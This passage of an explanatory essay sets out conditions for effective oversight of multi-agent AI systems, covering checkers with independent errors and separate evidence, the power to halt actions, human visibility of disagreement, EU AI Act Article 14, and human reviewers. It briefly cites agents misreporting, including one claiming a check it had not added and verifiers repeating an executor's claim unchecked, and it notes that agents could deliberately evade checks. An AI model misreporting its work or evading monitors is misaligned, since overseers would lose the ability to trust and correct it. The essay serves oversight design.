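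- The checker has evidence that the agent did not supply.
- The checker can stop the action.
- An accountable person can see when the checkers disagree.

A checker needs to make different errors from the agent it checks. If an agent asks a copy of itself with the same context to check its answer, the copy will accept whatever the agent found convincing, apart from some random variation, so its approval adds very little. A model from another company may be better, but Kohli's results show that using a different company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. The only way to know is to measure how often the checker and the agent are wrong together on questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples for this purpose.

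A checker that makes different errors from the agent doesn't help much if it has only the agent's own account to go on. In the example with three checkers, the fault lay in the transcript, and a better model might have been misled too. In CooperBench, one agent reported adding a check that was missing after the merge, and no partner in that position could have seen the code. Some of TeamBench's Verifiers had access to the evidence but repeated the Executor's claim instead. A checker should therefore run the tests, open the file or query the database itself. It also has to accept what it finds, unlike the PARLEY pair that agreed to reject a correct report from its checking tool.

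Gathering outside evidence takes extra resources, so some systems look for it only when the vote is close. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes one that calls on a logic solver when five models split three to two. It also argues that average measures of independence miss the value of outside evidence in these close votes. This approach settles doubtful cases efficiently, but a system that waits for a split will never examine the unanimous errors that a misleading passage produces.

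The power to stop an action matters because some actions are hard to undo. If a reviewer discovers after B's migration that the tests were failing, that helps with the next release but doesn't prevent the damage. Knight and Leveson mention two older systems that handled this well. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if the outputs differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, because each had a safe state to fall back on. Agents' work often has a safe state too, such as leaving a release on hold, and the harness can enforce it.

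The fourth condition requires a person, partly because agents can't settle every disagreement. A and B disagreed about what the manager's sentence meant. If C had sided with B, a vote would have approved the migration, but the manager is the one who knows what the instruction was supposed to mean. A person also has to correct the cause. In the clinic experiment, an office memo conflicted with the written procedure, and checking among the agents would not have changed either document.

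The person overseeing the agents has to see their disagreement, which a majority vote hides. Kohli's panel was right 91 percent of the time when it was unanimous and 63 percent of the time when it wasn't. Someone who receives only the final answer can't tell whether the panel was unanimous.

Oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nobody had to be watching when Heng's harness blocked the twenty-first command, but a person had chosen the limit and could change it. Developers already rely on partial review on a large scale. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), they use models to monitor training episodes, and people look at only some of what the models flag. Such a system can still provide oversight if people choose sensibly what to read and act on what they find, but not if most of the flags go unread.

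These conditions concern honest mistakes. A check could meet all four and still fail against agents that deliberately try to evade it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

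Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is August 2028, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the original proposal would delay.

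Article 14 is strong on the two conditions about people and power because it requires human overseers and gives them a way to intervene. A company therefore couldn't comply just by having agents approve one another's work, though the agents' checks could still help the overseer notice problems.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers errors and evidence in less detail. Its clearest rule about them applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't require checkers to use separate evidence, or require anyone to measure how often they make the same mistake.

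Suppose an employer in the EU used a panel of five agents, like the one in Mansuri and colleagues' experiment, to choose between job applicants. The panel would very likely count as high-risk. The employer could give a member of staff the panel's recommendation, a summary of its reasons and a button to reject it. That person could intervene but might never learn that two agents had dissented, or that the panel had overlooked most of the private findings. This arguably falls short of *effective* oversight, and regulators may come to read the article that way. The duty to interpret the output correctly supports the same argument. But the article doesn't mention disagreement among a system's components, presumably because its drafters had single systems in mind.

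### Human reviewers share errors too

People also make correlated errors, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so it may seem unfair to reject agreement among agents for that reason and then rely on people. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people had an effective number of between 4.0 and 5.8. This was higher than for the models, but the comparison favours people because a human majority had determined the correct answers. People are also slow, get tired and defer to machines.

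The objection is right that being human does not in itself qualify someone as a reviewer. A reviewer's value depends on whether their errors coincide with those of the agents under review. To show this by extending the example with three checkers, suppose a fourth joins and the verdict counts as unanimous only if all four agree.

| Fourth checker | Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|
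| None | 5.8% |
| An agent like the others, with the same transcript | 6.1% |
| A person who is wrong 10% of the time and misled by the same passages | 6.1% |
| A person who is wrong 10% of the time, with separate evidence | 0.7% |
| A person who is wrong 30% of the time, with separate evidence | 2.6% |

The last two rows assume that the person's errors are independent of the agents' errors. A person who reads only the transcript is no better than a fourth agent. Adding either one makes unanimous verdicts slightly less reliable, because it breaks up some correct agreements but none of the wrong ones caused by the misleading passage. A person who looks at separate evidence helps a great deal, even with three times the agents' error rate. An agent whose errors were equally independent would help just as much.

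Human reviewers are useful partly because they have access to different evidence, such as what the manager meant or what the patient's medicine box says, and partly because of accountability. A person or an organisation can be held responsible for a bad decision and can change the rules that led to it. These reasons don't depend on people being more accurate than agents. Agents can help with both evidence and accountability, but they can't take over the responsibility.

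Reviewers with limited time should read the cases where agents disagree and also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts against separate evidence. Reading only the disagreements would mean reviewing 14 percent of the cases in the original example, but, as with the logic solver, it would miss unanimous errors. If 5.8 percent of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error.
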